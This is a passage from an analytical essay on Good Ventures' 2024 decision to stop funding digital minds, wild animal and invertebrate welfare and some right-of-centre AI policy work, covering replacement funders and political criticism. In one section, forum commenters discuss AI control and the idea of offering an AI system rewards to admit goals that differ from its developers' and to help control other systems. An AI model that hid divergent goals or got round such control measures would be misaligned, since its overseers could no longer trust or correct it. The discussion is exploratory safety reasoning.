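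*Come to Manifest 2026* (2026) promised "clear community guidelines" and "well-curated attendees", which it said earlier attendees had valued. It did not mention the dispute. It also asked readers to help fill the festival with "the most stellar, thoughtful, kind humans you know", much as Chen had hoped to in 2024. The venue was still Lighthaven, and anyone could still offer to host a session.

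## Digital minds, wild animals and invertebrates

Outsiders find work on digital minds, wild animals and invertebrates strange in itself, and few of them could name anyone who does it, whereas Manifest's critics objected to particular guests. In June 2024, Good Ventures decided not to fund these areas, although it had funded some of the work for years and Open Philanthropy's staff had hoped to do more.

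### What the researchers study

People who study digital minds ask whether an AI system could have experiences or interests, how anyone could find out, and how society should treat such a system. Critics can easily object that nobody knows of any such mind. One forum user reported that even highly educated friends thought it very strange to spend money on this. The user also described a hostile article that a journalist could write about rich people in Silicon Valley who put an AI hobby ahead of millions of real minds that are suffering now.

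Good Ventures had funded work on digital minds on a small scale before it turned down a full programme in 2024. Its *Université de Montréal — Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* records a grant of $210,552 in September 2021 for research on AI consciousness and moral patienthood, meaning whether a being's interests matter morally. Two months later, Open Philanthropy recommended another $237,931 for the same project to an AI institute in Montreal, according to its *Mila — Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*. Open Philanthropy filed both grants under the risks of advanced AI.

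Wild animal welfare researchers study how individual animals fare in nature, such as whether a mouse is hungry or in pain, while conservationists usually focus on whether a species will survive. Wild animals outnumber farmed ones by several orders of magnitude. Many species produce huge numbers of young that die early, so some researchers suspect the average life in the wild is quite bad. Many people find this absurd or alarming, because it implies that parasites and hard winters are problems people ought to solve.

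In practice the field is much less radical than that. Rethink Priorities' *A landscape analysis of wild animal welfare* looked at five organisations and found that they mainly try to interest academics, have concentrated on mammals and birds, and are cautious about controversial efforts to reduce harms that people did not cause. One of their more practical ideas is to control city rats with contraceptives instead of poisons that kill slowly and painfully.

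Open Philanthropy made its first grant in this field in 2019. Its largest grantee in the field was Wild Animal Initiative, a nonprofit that does its own research and gives grants to university scientists. Longterm Wiki's *Wild Animal Initiative — Animal Welfare Research* reproduces the record of a two-year, $3.5 million grant made in June 2021. A three-year, $6 million grant followed. By 2024 Wild Animal Initiative was receiving about $2 million a year from Open Philanthropy, roughly half its budget, according to *Wild Animal Initiative has urgent need for more funding* (2024) by Cameron Meyer Shorb, the organisation's executive director. Meyer Shorb had expected Open Philanthropy to maintain or slightly increase this support and to start funding new projects, perhaps including a field trial of contraceptives for urban rats.

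Invertebrate welfare work mostly concerns farmed shrimp and insects. Researchers ask whether these animals can suffer and, if so, what would reduce their suffering. The best-known group, Shrimp Welfare Project, gives producers electrical stunners so that shrimp are unconscious when they die, instead of slowly suffocating in air or being chilled to death in icy water. Shrimp are tiny and cheap, and many people doubt that they feel anything. Open Philanthropy supplied 80–90% of the group's funding.

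### Would people confuse AI welfare with AI safety?

Moskovitz argued that digital minds research makes AI safety look like a fear of conscious machines, as in *Terminator*. His argument was about what people infer from a donor's grants. Someone who believes the danger is like the one in the film may watch for signs of consciousness and miss the signs that matter, since an AI system can cause a catastrophe without feeling anything, for instance by pursuing a badly chosen goal or helping someone make a pathogen.

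He regarded this as a tactical drawback but denied that it made the research harmful overall. He noted that the research was still cheap and that another funder, ideally one who would also help explain the work to the public, could reduce the drawback.

A change of funder helps only if people get the wrong idea about AI risk from seeing who funds the work. If they get it from headlines about conscious AI, the funder hardly matters. Moskovitz also gave no example of anyone confused in this way. The friends in the forum user's story objected to spending money on minds that do not exist yet, which is a complaint about priorities rather than a mistaken belief about AI risk.

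AI companies have since linked the two subjects far more publicly than a foundation could. The Digital Minds Newsletter's *Digital minds in 2025* describes how Anthropic, which develops Claude, expanded its work on model welfare that year and introduced a "bail button" for distressed behaviour. The company's report on Claude 4 devoted 22 of its 123 pages to whether the model might matter morally, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Digital sentience funding opportunities* (2025). Good Ventures can now do little to stop people associating the two subjects, whatever the argument was worth in 2024.

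Habryka mainly replied that the research bears directly on AI strategy. He mentioned AI control, which covers methods for getting useful work out of AI systems safely even if they do not share their developers' aims. Developers who restrict and monitor such a system need to know whether it has interests they are overriding. He also thought a movement trying to control these minds had "seriously lost its path" if it never asked whether they mattered.

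Another commenter gave a more specific example. Developers might offer an AI system something it wants in return for admitting that its goals differ from theirs, and perhaps for helping to control other systems. They would have to know what the system wants, if it wants anything, and convince it that they would keep their promise. The commenter suggested a foundation, run by people who are strict about honouring promises to AIs, that could hold assets on the system's behalf.

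A third commenter doubted that this would work because the AI system would suspect a trick, with good reason. Developers can alter its internal workings, and it would probably be easier to convince it of a false offer than a real one. Someone else worried that governments would not tolerate a system of property outside ordinary law.

Deals of this kind are a good reason to study what AI systems prefer and whether they can report it accurately, but a weaker reason to study consciousness, since a system could respond to an offer without feeling anything. Habryka's reply therefore supports some parts of the field much better than others, and those parts have received more attention since 2024. By the end of 2025 Anthropic had made internal commitments about keeping promises, and in 2026 *New round of digital minds funding opportunities at Longview* asked for more work on preferences, models'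 reports about themselves and trade with AI agents.

People who accept that the question matters may still think it can wait. One participant in the thread expected little or no AI suffering before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental work, and thought AGI would make the question much easier to answer. Another replied that people could have said the same about farmed animals before cheap meat became common, and that factory farming is now very hard to undo. A third put the chance of little suffering before AGI at about 75%, but did not find that very reassuring, because "after AGI" might mean two years after, with vast numbers of digital minds already running.

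The best available forecasts support both sides a little. Two editors of the newsletter surveyed 67 experts, whose median estimate was a 20% chance of digital minds by 2030 and 50% by 2050. Most (89%) thought digital minds were unlikely to arrive before AGI, so there may be time for AI to help with the research. But many also expected the number of digital minds to grow quickly after the first appeared, which would leave little time to act on the results. People who study digital minds are presumably more inclined than most to expect them, so these dates may be too early.

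### Which areas the press attacked

Habryka said he would be very surprised if digital minds turned out to be damaging for public relations. Another commenter observed that hostile coverage had mostly concerned work Good Ventures was keeping, and the best-known stories largely support this. Journalists had written about FTX's fraud, the manor house at Wytham and Open Philanthropy's influence on AI policy. Good Ventures went on funding AI policy, and the other two were not research areas that it could leave. People perceived work on wild animals and shrimp as risky, but it had apparently never caused a scandal. A forum user pointed out that Wytham, which had caused one, was not a weird purchase.

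The commenter's observation holds for digital minds, wild animals and invertebrates. The rationality community, which Good Ventures also left, is the clear exception. In June 2024, the month Good Ventures announced its exits, the Guardian published an article attacking events at Lighthaven, the kind of gathering that Moskovitz no longer wanted to be responsible for.

Past coverage is also a limited guide to future coverage. Journalists have much more reason to notice a programme worth tens of millions of dollars than research grants worth $448,000. AI consciousness became a regular subject in the mainstream press in 2025, after Good Ventures had decided to stay out. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, warned developers not to build systems that seem conscious and wrote that there was "zero evidence" of consciousness in current ones. Robert Long, who studies AI welfare, replied that the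 research Suleyman cited had found no obvious technical barrier to building conscious systems in the near future. Other articles described chatbot users who developed delusions, including the belief that the AI was conscious or divine.

These critics mostly worried about companies, chatbots and what users believe. Mark MacCarthy came closer to the attack the forum user had imagined when he argued, in an article for the Brookings Institution, that scarce resources would be better spent on other problems. That criticism is mild, and a donor could answer it. On this evidence, Moskovitz was right that the subject would attract attention, but the attention did little visible harm to the people who paid for the research.

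Some charities try to use the oddness of their cause to raise money. In late 2025 the fundraising group FarmKind ran a campaign for Shrimp Welfare Project that included about 25 blog posts and a public debate, moderated by the philosopher Peter Singer, on whether people should donate to help shrimp. FarmKind evidently expected the argument to attract more donors than it put off.

### Insects, shrimp and a lack of conviction

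Moskovitz stopped funding work on insects because he was not convinced they deserved money that could help chickens, cows or pigs. This reason had little to do with what outsiders might think. The farm animal budget stayed the same size, so money withheld from shrimp or insects could go to chickens, cows or pigs instead.

The disagreement depends on how much weight a small animal's welfare deserves. In *Shrimp Welfare Project's 100B ambition* (2025), the charity's co-founder estimated that its stunners help 1,400 shrimp per dollar each year. If a campaign against cages helped 10 hens per dollar, a donor who preferred it would have to think that each hen gains at least 140 times as much as each shrimp. That view is defensible, since the shrimp gains an easier death and the hen may gain a year outside a cage. Favourable press for either charity would not change the donor's view.

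Coefficient Giving's later grantmaking suggests that the donors didn't object to the method or the setting. In February 2026, it offered about $7 million for technology to reduce the suffering of fish during capture and slaughter, work that closely resembles stunning shrimp (Coefficient Giving, 2026). The money comes from a fund that may include other donors, so the offer doesn't show exactly what Moskovitz and Tuna are unwilling to support.

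Wild Animal Initiative heard a similar explanation. Several sources told Meyer Shorb that Open Philanthropy still considered the group effective, but that Good Ventures' board wanted to concentrate on causes it had supported for longer and believed in more. So of the areas discussed here, only digital minds has a documented public-image argument against it.

A donor can also have good reasons for lacking conviction. One critic of Wild Animal Initiative argued that policymakers rarely listen to academics, that many published findings fail to replicate, and that it would take decades and tens of millions of dollars to learn whether the group's plan worked. The critic first called the group several orders of magnitude less cost-effective than a leading charity, then claimed only that other groups might be more cost-effective. A defender pointed out that the critic had counted the group's papers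 but not its main activity, making grants. The defender added that animal charities could not tell whether their own reforms help without academic research on animal welfare. Both sides had a point, because the group was making progress in building a research field but could not yet show that it had helped many wild animals.

Shrimp Welfare Project faces a more immediate uncertainty about whether its stunners make slaughter humane in practice. When a reader asked its co-founder how confident he was that a given stunner did so, he declined to give a figure because the results varied too much between sites. Shrimp can regain consciousness before they die if workers handle the stage after stunning badly, and in 2025 the charity concluded that it had to be present at every installation. Its estimate of 4.5 billion shrimp helped per year also includes shrimp covered by stunners that producers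 have only committed to using.

Another critic questioned whether stunning does any good overall. If it makes shrimp slightly more expensive, some people will eat farmed fish instead. That changes how much land farmers use to grow feed, and so how many tiny animals live in the soil. The critic estimated that the effect on soil animals would outweigh the benefit to shrimp if only 0.0374% of the affected consumption shifted to fish. This figure depends on how much welfare one assigns to an animal with very few neurons, and the critic did not know whether the soil animals would gain or lose. The same argument would cast doubt on most efforts to change what people farm, including those for chickens, so it is a poor reason to stop working on shrimp in particular.

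### Who replaced the money

The Navigation Fund, a foundation set up by Jed McCaleb, covered most of the immediate loss. In 2024 it made a non-binding pledge to support, until the end of 2026, every recurring grantee that Open Philanthropy's farm animal programme could no longer fund. Meyer Shorb explained the terms in *Update on the wild animal welfare funding landscape* (2024). The table shows what the main grantees reported.

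| Grantee | Support it lost | Replacement | What remained uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wild Animal Initiative | About $2 million a year, ending June 2026 | About $1 million for the rest of 2026 | About $2 million a year from 2027, and planned growth |
| New York University's wild animal programme | Support ending August 2025 | About $200,000 a year until the end of 2026 | Planned growth |
| Shrimp Welfare Project | 80–90% of its funding, ending December 2025 | The Navigation Fund, through 2026 | No gap in late 2025 |
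| Rethink Priorities, insects | Much of its invertebrate funding | The Navigation Fund, through 2026 | Other invertebrate projects |
| Rethink Priorities, digital minds | An uncertain but significant sum | Some short-term money | No long-term commitment in 2024 |

Rethink Priorities was one of the first groups to describe its losses. A few months after the announcement, a staff member wrote that the Navigation Fund had secured Rethink's insect work through 2026, but that its other invertebrate and wild animal projects had no secure funding. Meyer Shorb gave a slightly different account, writing that the pledge did not cover Rethink's wild animal programme because the programme had not been receiving Open Philanthropy's money for wild animal work. The staff member's remark about lost funding for digital minds work was openly speculative, and nobody has published a figure for it.

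Open Philanthropy paid existing grantees the money it had already promised. Longterm Wiki's *New York University — Wild Animal Welfare Program (2024)* also lists a $200,000 exit grant for the university's programme in July 2024. The promised money gave Wild Animal Initiative's staff almost exactly two years from the announcement to find replacement funding.

Through the end of 2026, the recurring animal grantees kept most of their existing funding but lost the growth they had been expecting. The Navigation Fund had not previously treated wild animals as a priority, and Meyer Shorb did not expect it to make further grants in the field until at least 2027. He knew of no other interested funder that could give $3 million or more a year. New projects, such as the rat trial or a multi-university research consortium, had lost their most likely backer.

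The total loss is impossible to calculate, partly because the Navigation Fund never published a list of the groups it rescued. One commenter said, without explaining why, that at least one of those groups thought being named in connection with the pledge would hurt its public image. Charities worry about association risk too, and in this case the worry made it harder for other donors to see which gaps remained.

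The rescue is also relevant to the argument between Habryka and Moskovitz over whether strange ideas attract donors. McCaleb was one of Habryka's examples, and McCaleb's foundation did step in to pay for the strangest part of Good Ventures' animal portfolio. But it did so after an emergency, which is weaker evidence than if it had sought out wild animal welfare on its own. The episode fits Moskovitz's hope for a division of labour just as well, since each donor ended up with work it was willing to support.

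### Ideas that used to be embarrassing

A commenter on Berger's announcement argued that today's respectable animal projects grew out of ideas that once looked like a public relations risk. The commenter was extremely confident that Wild Animal Initiative would not exist without the earlier, more provocative writing about suffering in nature, though they thought most outsiders who encounter the group now see an ordinary scientific organisation. They also thought donors would never have paid to stun shrimp if effective altruists had been careful about their image between 2010 and 2021.

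Scientists have become more receptive to wild animal welfare. Meyer Shorb reported that conferences that had once rejected Wild Animal Initiative's proposed sessions were accepting them, and a leading British animal welfare conference chose wild animals for its keynote address in 2024. According to the group's *Funding priorities for Wild Animal Initiative in 2026* (2025), by late 2025 it had funded 84 research teams and won its first grants from foundations outside effective altruism. Eleven supermarket chains had adopted welfare policies for shrimp.

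We can learn little from these successes about the ideas that failed. If effective altruists explored ten strange ideas in 2010 and two became respectable, people will remember those two. The other eight may still have been worth trying, as Karnofsky's case for hits-based giving implies, but only if they did not make the successful ones harder to fund.

Wild Animal Initiative also became respectable partly by avoiding provocative proposals. It pays biologists to measure welfare and does not campaign to remove predators. Its history could equally be evidence that a strange idea does better when its supporters present it carefully. By the commenter's own account, the most widely accepted animal work, on caged chickens and alternatives to meat, began with groups outside effective altruism, so the movement's tolerance for embarrassment contributed little to it.

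The argument makes one part of the 2024 decision harder to defend on grounds of reputation. If wild animal research already looks normal to outsiders, Good Ventures stopped funding it after the early embarrassment had passed and only the benefits remained. In that case, conviction is a more likely explanation for this exit than fear of bad press. The commenter proposed that animal charities manage their own reputations, distancing themselves from effective altruism if necessary, so that one funder's caution would not determine what the whole movement explores.

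### Funding in 2026

Of these areas, digital minds research has recovered most clearly. Longview Philanthropy, the Navigation Fund and Macroscopic Ventures launched a joint programme of grants and fellowships in May 2025, when only a few dozen people worked on the subject full-time. The Digital Minds Newsletter describes it as the first large-scale funding call specifically for the field. In the 2026 round, Longview offered between $50,000 and $2 million for organisations and projects, and fellowships of $55,000 to $150,000, according to *Digital Minds*, a listing on the effectivealtruism.org opportunities board. A single $2 million grant would be more than four times what Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy put into the Montreal project.

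Good Ventures has been open to funding the field again since October 2025. New groups have formed, and three research training programmes ran fellowships or mentoring on digital sentience in early 2026, according to *The Vatican, AI legal personhood, and Claude's constitution* (2026). Rethink Priorities started an AI Cognition Initiative and set a core budget of $7.5 million for 2026 across all its subjects, so its 2024 losses did not cripple it.

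Invertebrate work relies on the Navigation Fund and several much smaller sources. EA Funds' *July to December 2025* describes a grant of $214,678 to Rethink Priorities, whose neglected animals programme lacked flexible money to coordinate its projects and respond to new opportunities. Animal Charity Evaluators' *Announcing Our Latest Movement Grants Disbursement* (2025) reports a $50,000 grant to an unnamed insect welfare group. Shrimp Welfare Project is much better funded. It reported no funding gap in late 2025, though it sought another $5–10 million to expand, perhaps across an entire shrimp-producing country.

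Of these fields, wild animal welfare is the most exposed. Wild Animal Initiative had feared a budget cut of about 40%, to $2.4 million, but budgeted $3.77 million for 2025 and aimed for $4.1 million in 2026. In late 2025 it was only $267,000 short of that target. But the last half-year of Open Philanthropy's grant and the Navigation Fund's pledge together come to about $2 million, nearly half the target, so the group has not yet had to run for a full year without either funder.

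One commenter put spending on the whole field at around $5 million a year. In Rethink Priorities' *Five Wild Animal Welfare Organizations estimate $3-8M in room for additional funding* (2026), five groups estimated that together they could use another $3.16 million to $8.23 million in 2027. Nobody independently checked their estimates, and two other groups declined to take part. The report discusses a separate fund for wild animals, partly because general animal funders can change their minds and leave the field without support again. It also warns that a new fund could lead other donors to assume somebody else has taken care of the problem.

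The Navigation Fund planned to decide in late 2026 whether to renew its support for Wild Animal Initiative. Two years earlier, Meyer Shorb had guessed that the chance of the fund supporting the group was above 50% through 2027 but below 50% through 2028.

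## AI policy groups on the American right

In 2024 Habryka also wrote that, as far as he could piece together, Open Philanthropy did not want to fund anything "even slightly right of center in any policy work". He attributed this to Moskovitz, a major donor to the Democratic Party, who he believed did not want links with anything that looked right-wing. Habryka labelled the comment as speculation, though he was quite confident of the broad trend.

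Chen reposted the claim on 6 November 2024, the day after Donald Trump won the presidential election, in answer to Tremlett's question about who had lost funding. The next day Zachary Robinson replied, "This is false," but offered no evidence. Robinson has run the Centre for Effective Altruism since February 2024. Before that he was Open Philanthropy's chief of staff and managed its communications and grantmaking teams, according to the Centre's *Meet the team*. He knew Open Philanthropy well, but he had left before Good Ventures announced its exits.

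Habryka answered that several people at Open Philanthropy, or close to it, seemed to agree that it was very hesitant to fund anything associated with the right. He suggested milder wording that he thought matched Robinson's actual view, which was that Open Philanthropy had become much more hesitant about right-leaning groups but would still overcome that hesitation in many cases if a project looked good enough. Habryka had already accepted elsewhere that Open Philanthropy funded explicitly bipartisan work, and he thought many of its staff would love to support more groups on the right.

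### What Open Philanthropy confirmed

Muehlhauser, who worked on Open Philanthropy's AI governance and policy team, wrote between the election and Trump's inauguration that almost all the American AI policy work Open Philanthropy funded was nonpartisan or bipartisan. But he said most people in the field were personally left of centre and had more contacts on that side, so he considered work with conservative audiences "especially urgent and neglected". His team regularly recommended such projects to "several funders".

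A commenter noticed that Muehlhauser had not said Good Ventures was one of them. He then confirmed that Good Ventures had told his team "some time ago" that it did not think it was the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. He described the limits as fuzzy, subject to change and "pretty far" from what Habryka had claimed. He did not say which kinds of advocacy they covered.

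Habryka was therefore right that a restriction existed, although Robinson was right that the sweeping claim was false. Someone who read only Robinson's three words, or only Muehlhauser's first comment, would not have learned of the restriction. The commenter who drew it out did not object to a donor declining work that conflicts with its values, but thought that such an important funder should be open about what it will not support so that others can adjust. For example, someone who cares about an area the funder won't support might earn money to donate to it instead of working in it.

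Muehlhauser doubted that the restriction should change what anyone did. His team had looked for right-of-centre projects for years and found only a few that seemed good enough. Other donors had millions of dollars available for them, maybe tens of millions, so he thought the field was short of good projects rather than money.

Habryka did not believe this. According to Muehlhauser, the other donors turned down most of what Open Philanthropy recommended to them. Habryka also thought Open Philanthropy had never met most of the people who could do such work, partly because of its own and Good Ventures' earlier choices. He knew of one or two such projects that had found money with some involvement from Open Philanthropy, and his impression was that it had been slightly unhelpful. Muehlhauser guessed that his team had not thought those projects were very good.

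Both men could be right about the shortage. Suppose 20 people could each start a good conservative AI policy group, but 16 of them stay in their current jobs because they expect Open Philanthropy, the field's largest donor, to refuse them. Open Philanthropy then receives four proposals, funds them all and truthfully reports that it has more money than projects. Its restriction would still have helped cause the shortage. Neither man gave figures for how many people had been put off.

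They also disagreed about how much the other donors contributed. Habryka estimated that Good Ventures supplied about 95% of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced. Muehlhauser said this was wrong, including for his own team, and Habryka accepted that the share could be substantially lower in AI policy, the field where Good Ventures' restriction applied.

### Checking the claim against grants

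Habryka's critics named several grantees as counterexamples. The weakest is Civita, a Norwegian think tank that Open Philanthropy cited as an example of building right-of-centre support for foreign aid. The grant contradicts Habryka's phrase "any policy work" if taken literally. But his explanation concerned Moskovitz's ties to the Democratic Party, and a grant for work with conservative politicians in Oslo is a poor test of that explanation.

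Open Philanthropy had made three grants to the Niskanen Center, an American group, for its work on immigration policy. People from the libertarian Cato Institute founded the center, but the commenter who raised it described it as centrist with a libertarian bent. The same commenter gave a better example, the American Conservative Union, which runs CPAC, the conservative movement's best-known annual conference. In 2021 Open Philanthropy supported the union's Nolan Center for Justice as part of a programme on criminal justice reform, so it had once been willing to fund an unmistakably conservative organisation when the two agreed on a goal. This is weak evidence about 2024, since Habryka was describing a recent change, and most of the other groups in that programme appeared to lean left.

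The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank, is the most informative case because the money was for AI policy. In June 2023, Open Philanthropy recommended a first grant of $552,500 for its research and advocacy on AI safety. Good Ventures' grant record, *Foundation for American Innovation*, lists a second grant of $423,500 in July 2024, the month after Good Ventures announced it was leaving some areas, and describes it as an exit grant.

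Open Philanthropy had therefore recommended almost $1 million for right-of-centre AI policy work in America, which refutes Habryka's claim as he worded it. But the second payment was meant to be the last, although Good Ventures was not leaving AI policy as a whole. The think tank probably fell under the restriction that Muehlhauser described a few months later, and if so, the restriction was in force by July 2024. Open Philanthropy did not explain the exit in its description of the grant, so it may also have been disappointed with the work.

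As a broader check, Habryka gave OpenAI's o1-preview model a spreadsheet of Open Philanthropy's grants since January 2024 and asked whether any went to a right-of-centre political organisation in the United States. The model found none. Jeff Kaufman, another forum user, asked him to repeat the test for the left, and the model picked out 11 of 151 grants, about 7%. They included two to groups that campaign for more housing and two to the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Kaufman did not think housing policy clearly belonged to either side, and doubted that people had global health and animal advocacy in mind.

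The test is nearly useless for this dispute because none of the 11 grants concerned AI. The latest of them was from June 2024, so the spreadsheet may not have included the think tank's exit grant.

### Why the restriction existed

There is less evidence about motive. Habryka said that Moskovitz had made "relatively concrete statements" about not wanting to fund the right, but did not quote them. The commenter who raised the Nolan Center thought the real objection was to people with racist views, like those critics complained about at Manifest, rather than to conservatives in general. That may explain some of Moskovitz's distaste for the rationality community, but it is a poor explanation for ending grants to a think tank for work on AI safety policy.

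David Mathers, a forum user, distinguished two motives Good Ventures might have for declining right-wing projects, which look the same to outsiders. It might think the projects' ideas are bad, a reason Mathers found unobjectionable. Or it might decline projects it considers good so that Moskovitz keeps his influence with important Democrats. Mathers called this "a lot dodgier" and suspected it was closer to the truth, though he too was guessing. Moskovitz's stated fear of political retribution fits a third possibility, that he wanted to draw less attention from either party.

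One AI safety researcher defended even the motive that Mathers disliked. He thought presidential elections mattered so much for AI that he would give up all of Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants if the organization could choose the winning party each time. On that view, a smaller gain in political influence could be worth losing some of the grants. Habryka replied that Open Philanthropy would have extremely little influence on who won, and that good AI policy depends on many details that an election does not settle. He also objected to hiding such a trade from the people it affected.

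The researcher's argument holds only if funding a conservative think tank reduces a donor's influence among Democrats, and nobody in the discussion showed that it does. Politicians in both parties are used to donors supporting groups on the other side that share a particular aim with them.

### Grantees who want to stay on good terms

Habryka worried most about the restriction's effect on other organisations. If the field's largest donor avoids one party, its grantees have a reason to avoid that party too, even when nobody tells them to. AI safety could then become a left-wing cause, and Republicans might oppose it for that reason alone.

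Fear of losing a main funder can lead a think tank to turn down fully funded work with conservatives. In a hypothetical case, Good Ventures supplies $1.6 million of a think tank's $2 million budget, and another donor offers to pay the full $200,000 cost of a project with conservative legislators. If the director thinks there is a 15% chance that the think tank will lose its main grant because of the project, the expected loss is $240,000, and she turns the offer down. At 10%, the expected loss is $160,000, and she might accept. Her decision depends on a guess about limits that Good Ventures has left unclear.

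Muehlhauser replied that Good Ventures "can and does directly fund lots of work" that engages with the right. He named the Horizon fellowship, which places people with technical knowledge in both Democratic and Republican congressional offices. He expected grantees to do more of this once Republicans controlled the presidency and both houses.

Habryka agreed that Horizon was bipartisan but thought its position was fragile. He guessed that it could lose its funding if a former fellow became a prominent Republican and publicly credited Horizon, but that a prominent Democrat doing the same would not be a problem. He was predicting how Good Ventures would react and gave no example of this happening.

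Another commenter put less weight on the word "bipartisan" and suggested asking what share of a group's staff are Republicans. The commenter granted that a group whose staff are 90% Democrats can do sincere bipartisan work, but said it may know few Republicans and understand their views only superficially. Muehlhauser responds well to the charge that grantees shun Republicans, but he doesn't address this concern, and by his own account most people in the field leaned left.

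Good Ventures may not be the best donor for a conservative group. A Republican staffer might discount a think tank's advice after learning that one of the Democratic Party's largest donors funds it. This association risk falls on the grantee, and it is a respectable reason for the donor to step aside. Muehlhauser has similarly written that some organisations achieve more with money from elsewhere, and that others prefer funders without Open Philanthropy's connections to AI companies or particular grantees.

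The Foundation for American Innovation did well without Good Ventures' money. It reported that in 2025 its headcount nearly tripled and it published more than 300 pieces of research and commentary. AI was one of its four largest programmes by funding. This supports Muehlhauser's view that other money was available, at least for an established group. But AI policy covers much more than safety, so the growth doesn't show that the foundation continued the work Open Philanthropy had paid for.

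One commenter wanted a new, more right-wing funder to take on everything Good Ventures found too awkward. That would solve conservative groups' funding problem but might do little about polarisation, since each party would then hear about AI mainly from organisations its own donors support.

### Attacks from the right

Caution about the right did not prevent attacks from it. In November 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that he accused effective altruist billionaires, including Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried, of using "propaganda money" to turn Americans against AI.

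Sacks relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies media coverage of technology. She had mapped hundreds of groups that work on existential risk from AI and traced much of their money to a few donors. By her count, these donors had given more than $1 billion, and Open Philanthropy was by far the largest. This part of the charge is well founded, and Manifund's figures for 2025 also support it. Bankman-Fried, however, had given nothing since FTX collapsed three years earlier.

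Sacks had much weaker evidence that the money changed public opinion. He cited polling in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in too many ways for that gap to show the effect of one group of donors. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, which are not the dangers these donors talk about. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson said the organisation supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" and leaders across the political spectrum recognised the risks.

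In 2026 critics concentrated on Anthropic. In a post on X that September, Kevin Bass called for Congress to investigate what he described as a "regulatory capture machine" (Bass 2026). He said Moskovitz had put Anthropic shares into Good Ventures worth $500 million in early 2025 and more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later, over half of the foundation's portfolio. Good Ventures' money also supports METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and the Tarbell Center, which supports journalists who cover AI. Bass concluded that the same fortune was paying both the people who raised the alarm and the people who judged whether Anthropic's models were safe, and that neither group could afford to see the company fail.

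If Bass's figures are right, he has identified a real conflict of interest. A foundation whose wealth has grown about fifteenfold with one company's share price has a large stake in that company's success, and its grantees should disclose the connection when they assess the company. But Bass goes well beyond this when he says the evaluator is "on Anthropic's payroll". In 2024 Habryka, a critic of Open Philanthropy, wrote that METR had been trying to avoid its money because of such conflicts.

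If Bass is right, people who depend on this money will also be gentle with AI companies. Muehlhauser had written that Open Philanthropy's grantees regularly criticised the companies and proposed rules that nearly all the companies opposed. When readers doubted this, he posted a list of examples. The list included two journalists at a publication that Open Philanthropy had never funded, and he withdrew only those two. Habryka thought criticism of Anthropic in particular was "slightly risky" for a grantee, especially if it was blunt, so the pressure that Bass alleges may exist in a weaker form.

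Three days after Bass's post, the conservative Washington Examiner published *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026), which made a similar charge. Open Philanthropy's funding of Tarbell is undisputed, but it doesn't show that Anthropic directs what Tarbell's journalists write.

Pirate Wires, a publication about technology and politics, attacked effective altruism as a philosophy that treats love for one's family as a defect. It said six grantmakers aligned with the movement gave $1.25 billion in 2025. The sum is plausible, since Coefficient Giving alone directed over $1 billion that year, but well under half of Coefficient's money went to AI safety, so the total would greatly overstate the budget of a campaign about AI. Another Pirate Wires article described Coefficient and Longview as likely channels for the fortunes that AI companies are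 now creating.

Berger told Smith that Coefficient was "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and did not have the same personal stakes as others in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI. But Smith described Coefficient as a favourite of Anthropic's executives and expected it to be one of the two main vehicles for the new AI fortunes. A donor's large shareholding would also be a stake in that rivalry, even if no one at Coefficient takes sides. Coefficient can answer critics who say that Anthropic controls it, but will have more trouble answering those who say only that the two have grown close.

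These attacks, like most of the earlier hostile coverage, concerned things Good Ventures had kept, so refusing money to a conservative think tank could not have prevented them. In 2024, a commenter complained that Open Philanthropy was in a "lose-lose" position, with a poor reputation among many journalists and policy people despite its efforts to avoid bad publicity.

The caution may still have been worthwhile. If Moskovitz mainly wanted to keep his standing among Democrats, criticism from a Trump adviser doesn't indicate whether he succeeded. No one can count the hostile articles that journalists would have written about grants Good Ventures never made. More conservative grantees might have vouched for the funder in Washington, or Sacks might have treated them as further proof that it was buying influence.

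### Since October 2025

Sacks made his charge about a month after Open Philanthropy's chief executive announced that Good Ventures would consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work, case by case. The change was too recent to have affected how Republicans saw the funder.

Neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient appears to have publicly identified a grant to a right-of-centre AI group that the change made possible. Such grants may exist, because other donors can fund Coefficient's recommendations without an entry in the public database, and a think tank may prefer not to publicise its funding source. Good Ventures' last clear payment to such a group on the public record is the exit grant of July 2024.

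The evidence of a change in personnel is better. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving appointed Caleb Watney to oversee its work on American AI policy. Watney had co-founded the Institute for Progress, a think tank that Coefficient supported early on. Before that he worked at the Progressive Policy Institute, which is close to moderate Democrats, and at two free-market institutions, the R Street Institute and the Mercatus Center. He presumably knows many of the right-of-centre people whom Habryka thought Open Philanthropy had never met, but his appointment does not show that Coefficient has made grants to them.

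In the same month, Public First Action, an advocacy group that favours AI safeguards, announced a $15 million project to win support for them among Republicans and conservatives (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). That is about 15 times what Open Philanthropy recommended for the Foundation for American Innovation across both grants.

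## How other funders handle association risk

Good Ventures dealt with association risk by leaving whole areas. Most other funders in the field check one applicant at a time, but a funder's reputation can suffer even when the check eventually works. In August 2022 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American nonprofit that works on risks from AI and nuclear weapons, decided to give $100,000 to a new Swedish foundation for a media project. The foundation's board consisted of the senior editors of Nya Dagbladet, a far-right online newspaper. FLI withdrew the offer in November without paying anything, but journalists in Sweden and abroad reported the offer in January.

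### An offer to a far-right newspaper

Expo, a Swedish organisation that investigates racist movements, broke the story. It called Nya Dagbladet pro-Nazi and quoted the editors' articles as evidence. On Holocaust Remembrance Day in 2020, the editor-in-chief, Markus Andersson, had disputed that the Nazis killed six million Jews. Another editor had urged readers to vote for the Nordic Resistance Movement, a violent neo-Nazi group, in Sweden's 2022 election.

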